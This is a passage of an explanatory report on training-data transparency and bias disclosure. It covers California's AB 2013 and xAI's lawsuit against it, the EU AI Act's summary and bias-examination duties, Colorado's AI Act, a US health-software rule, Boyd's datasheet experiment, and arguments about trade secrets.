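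The average score in the previous edition was 58, and Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a deterioration. Some companies did stop publishing information they had disclosed before. But the researchers also made many standards stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Participation also affects the scores, since seven companies prepared their own reports for the 2025 edition and the researchers had to search for public information about the other six.

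None of the 20 indicators on data covers bias. A company could earn all 20 points by listing its sources, instructions to workers, processing methods and mix of languages, without naming any group that the data misrepresent. The index covers the risks of the finished model separately. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

Wan and colleagues suggest that lawsuits discourage openness, because copyright cases give companies a reason to hide their sources and a report of a known risk could help someone who later sues over the harm. IBM's score shows that disclosure is possible despite these pressures, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may gain more from openness than a company that sells to consumers.

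### Do datasheets change what engineers do?

Counts of completed documents do not show whether anyone reads or acts on them. Karen Boyd tested this in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). She gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it for a machine-learning task. Eleven of them also had a datasheet.

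The engineers with a datasheet opened and referred to it. They also raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 without one. This is better evidence than the accounts of Google's teams in the previous section, because Boyd's study had a comparison group.

The experiment gives much weaker evidence about decisions. With groups this small, even a large difference could be due to chance. Suppose 9 of the 11 engineers with a datasheet and 5 of the 12 without one had refused to use the dataset. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant. Engineers thinking aloud for a researcher may also read more carefully than they would before a deadline.

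A better test would give many development teams the same flawed dataset, randomly assign some of them a statement of its known biases, and compare the finished models' error rates for each group. The example entry in the previous section might lead a team to relabel the tweets in African American English. If teams noticed the warning but still trained on the original labels, disclosure would not have helped the people whose posts the model removes.

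### Contents and biases in the law

A law can require developers to describe what a dataset contains, to look for biases in it, or to disclose any biases they know of. The main rules differ in which of these they require and who receives the information.

| Rule | Information about the data | Duties concerning bias | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Summary covering 12 topics | None | The public |
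| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of the training content | Document methods for detecting bias, where applicable | The public for the summary, regulators for the methods |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Origin, selection and labeling | Examine the data and reduce bias; report known risks to fundamental rights | Regulators and customers |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Summary of the types of data | Report known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | Customers and the attorney general |
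| US health-software rule of 2023 | How well the data represent patients | Describe how the developer managed bias and tested for fairness | Hospitals and doctors |

### California's training-data act

Since January 1, 2026, AB 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to people in California to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. It exempts some systems for security, aviation and defense.

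The 12 topics are:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the data serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points;
- the types of data;
- whether the data include material under copyright or other intellectual property rights;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
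- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them;
- when the developer collected them;
- when the developer first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The topics don't include bias, but California's lawyers argue that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. A detailed answer about sources or cleaning could do that. For example, if a developer published its list of forbidden words, researchers could test whether the list removed more text in one dialect than in another, as they did with C4.

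The summaries so far are much less detailed. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all the company's systems into broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018. It does not show how much of the text is in African American English, which filters OpenAI applied, or who the human trainers were.

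The law has no penalties of its own. An analysis for the state legislature expected it to be enforced through California's general unfair competition law, so the attorney general may have to persuade a court that a vague summary breaks the law. A case brought by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also raises the question of how much detail the state can demand.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. California replies that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product, which the state can require more easily than other speech, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

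On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. On the early evidence, he treated the summaries as commercial speech, which receives less protection, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that the decision concerned emergency relief and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

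xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in effect.

The case also matters for any future duty to disclose bias. A company can count the data points in a collection, but a "known bias" is often a judgement, such as the view of six reviewers that certain tweets were harmless, and the company could object more strongly to publishing that as its own statement. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of such a challenge by requiring companies to publish measurements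 and methods without making them adopt a conclusion about fairness.

### The EU's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In the European Commission's template, from July 2025, developers list their main data sources and the most important websites in the crawled text. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each. The template also covers measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content, but has no separate entry for bias.

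The list of domains could still help researchers more than OpenAI's broad categories do. Researchers could check, for instance, whether the largest sources include local newspapers from poorer areas. But they would learn little about communities whose writing is spread over thousands of small sites, because most of those sites would fall outside the top 10%.

The Act requires developers of these models to describe in their technical documentation how they obtained and selected the data and, where applicable, their methods for detecting "identifiable biases". They must give this information to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate the models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

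### The EU's duty to look for bias

The Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many tools for hiring, university admissions and credit scoring. Their developers must examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

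In the hiring example at the start, the developer would have to check whether the manager's decisions disadvantaged women and address any disadvantage it found. Recording that the labels came from those decisions would not be enough. The duty covers biases that a developer could find by looking, so developers can't avoid it by not checking, as they could under a rule limited to known biases.

Much of what the developer finds would stay out of public view. The technical file for regulators must describe where the data came from and how people labeled them. The Act uses the word "datasheets" for part of this file. Customers must receive instructions that explain known risks to fundamental rights and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. A rejected applicant has no general right to see either document.

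None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, people can still rely on existing laws against discrimination, but they may have to show harm without the documents that the Act will require.

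### May a developer hold sensitive data to test for bias?

To compare groups for bias, developers need to know who belongs to each one, and privacy law can limit their use of that information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not in this category, so a European firm can usually check for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

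The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use the restricted data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to meet several conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job;
- the developer limits access, uses safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and does not pass the data to others;
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the permitted storage period has ended, whichever comes first;
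- the developer records why it needed the data.

These conditions address part of the privacy objection to collecting sensitive attributes. A hiring company could ask a sample of applicants about their ethnicity, compare how often its model identifies the qualified people in each group, and then delete the answers. After that, nobody could repeat the check on the same people, and the company might have to collect the information again if it retrained its model the following year.

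The permission also does not require applicants to answer. If those who decline differ from those who respond, the comparison could be wrong for the reasons given in the section on audits.

### American rules that name bias

Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, came closer than California's to requiring disclosure of known biases. It covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Developers had to tell their customers about known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, summarize the types of training data, and explain how they had examined the data for possible bias. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

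In 2025, Colorado legislators delayed the start of the act from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and later considered replacing it with a narrower law. The 2024 text therefore shows how a state can write a duty to report bias, but it is not a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

The US health department adopted a more specific rule in December 2023 for software that hospitals use to manage pattients' records. From January 1, 2025, developers who supplied predictive algorithms with certified software had to give users a standard set of facts about each one. These included whether the algorithm used race, sex or age, how well its training data represented different groups, what the developer had done to manage bias, and the results of any fairness tests.

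A hospital with this information could have asked better questions about the algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. It would have known what the score measured and could have seen if a fairness result was missing. But a reassuring test result could also have misled the hospital, since the algorithm looked fair when the researchers compared its predictions with patients' costs.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulation program. Supporters of removal can argue that developers spend time on documents few doctors read. Boyd's experiment is too small to refute this, and she studied engineers rather than hospital staff.

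### Disclosures that leave out the reasons

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), Will Orr argues that more detailed summaries would still not make companies accountable, because a list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why the developers chose it. Developers build datasets through trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps. That account leaves out the decisions they argued about and the alternatives they rejected, so readers have little basis for challenging the result.

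One of his examples is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these programs find new pages or decide which to collect first. Such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites. Common Crawl discloses that it ranks sites by their links, so people can argue about whether its method neglects isolated communities, which they couldn't do if the method were secret.

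The criticism applies more to the summaries companies have published than to the text of California's law. Two of the law's 12 topics concern reasons, namely how the data serve the system's purpose and why the developer cleaned or processed them. These topics are worded loosely enough that a company can comply with a vague answer such as "to improve quality", so the problem may lie as much in enforcement as in the choice of topics.

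Reasons also have limits as evidence of bias. C4's creators used a list of forbidden words to keep out offensive text, but the list disproportionately removed documents in African American English. Researchers discovered this by measuring the list's effects, and no one could have learned it from the reason alone. A statement of reasons helps critics question a decision, but they also need figures on whom the decision affected.

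### The companies' reply

Companies respond that such details are among their most valuable secrets. In its complaint, xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It later told the appeals court that competitors could learn from even a partial list of sources which data to collect for their own models.

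The argument has some force against the disclosures that Orr wants. A rival could learn a great deal from a full account of how a company ranks web pages, which licensed collections improved its model, and which experiments failed. The argument has less force against the summaries that companies publish now. xAI's, for example, lists only broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups has joined a brief urging the appeals court to uphold the law, as described in S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

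A company could also disclose many biases without revealing its sources. If it reported that its filter removed 40% of documents in one dialect and 10% of documents overall, and explained how it had measured this, a competitor would learn almost nothing about which websites it had crawled or which publishers it had paid. Its reasons could reveal more, but it could give the sensitive ones to a regulator or an independent auditor under a duty of confidentiality, much as the EU's technical files allow.

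Protecting trade secrets is therefore a better reason to withhold a dataset's full contents than to withhold its known biases. The risk of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent to disclosing those biases.
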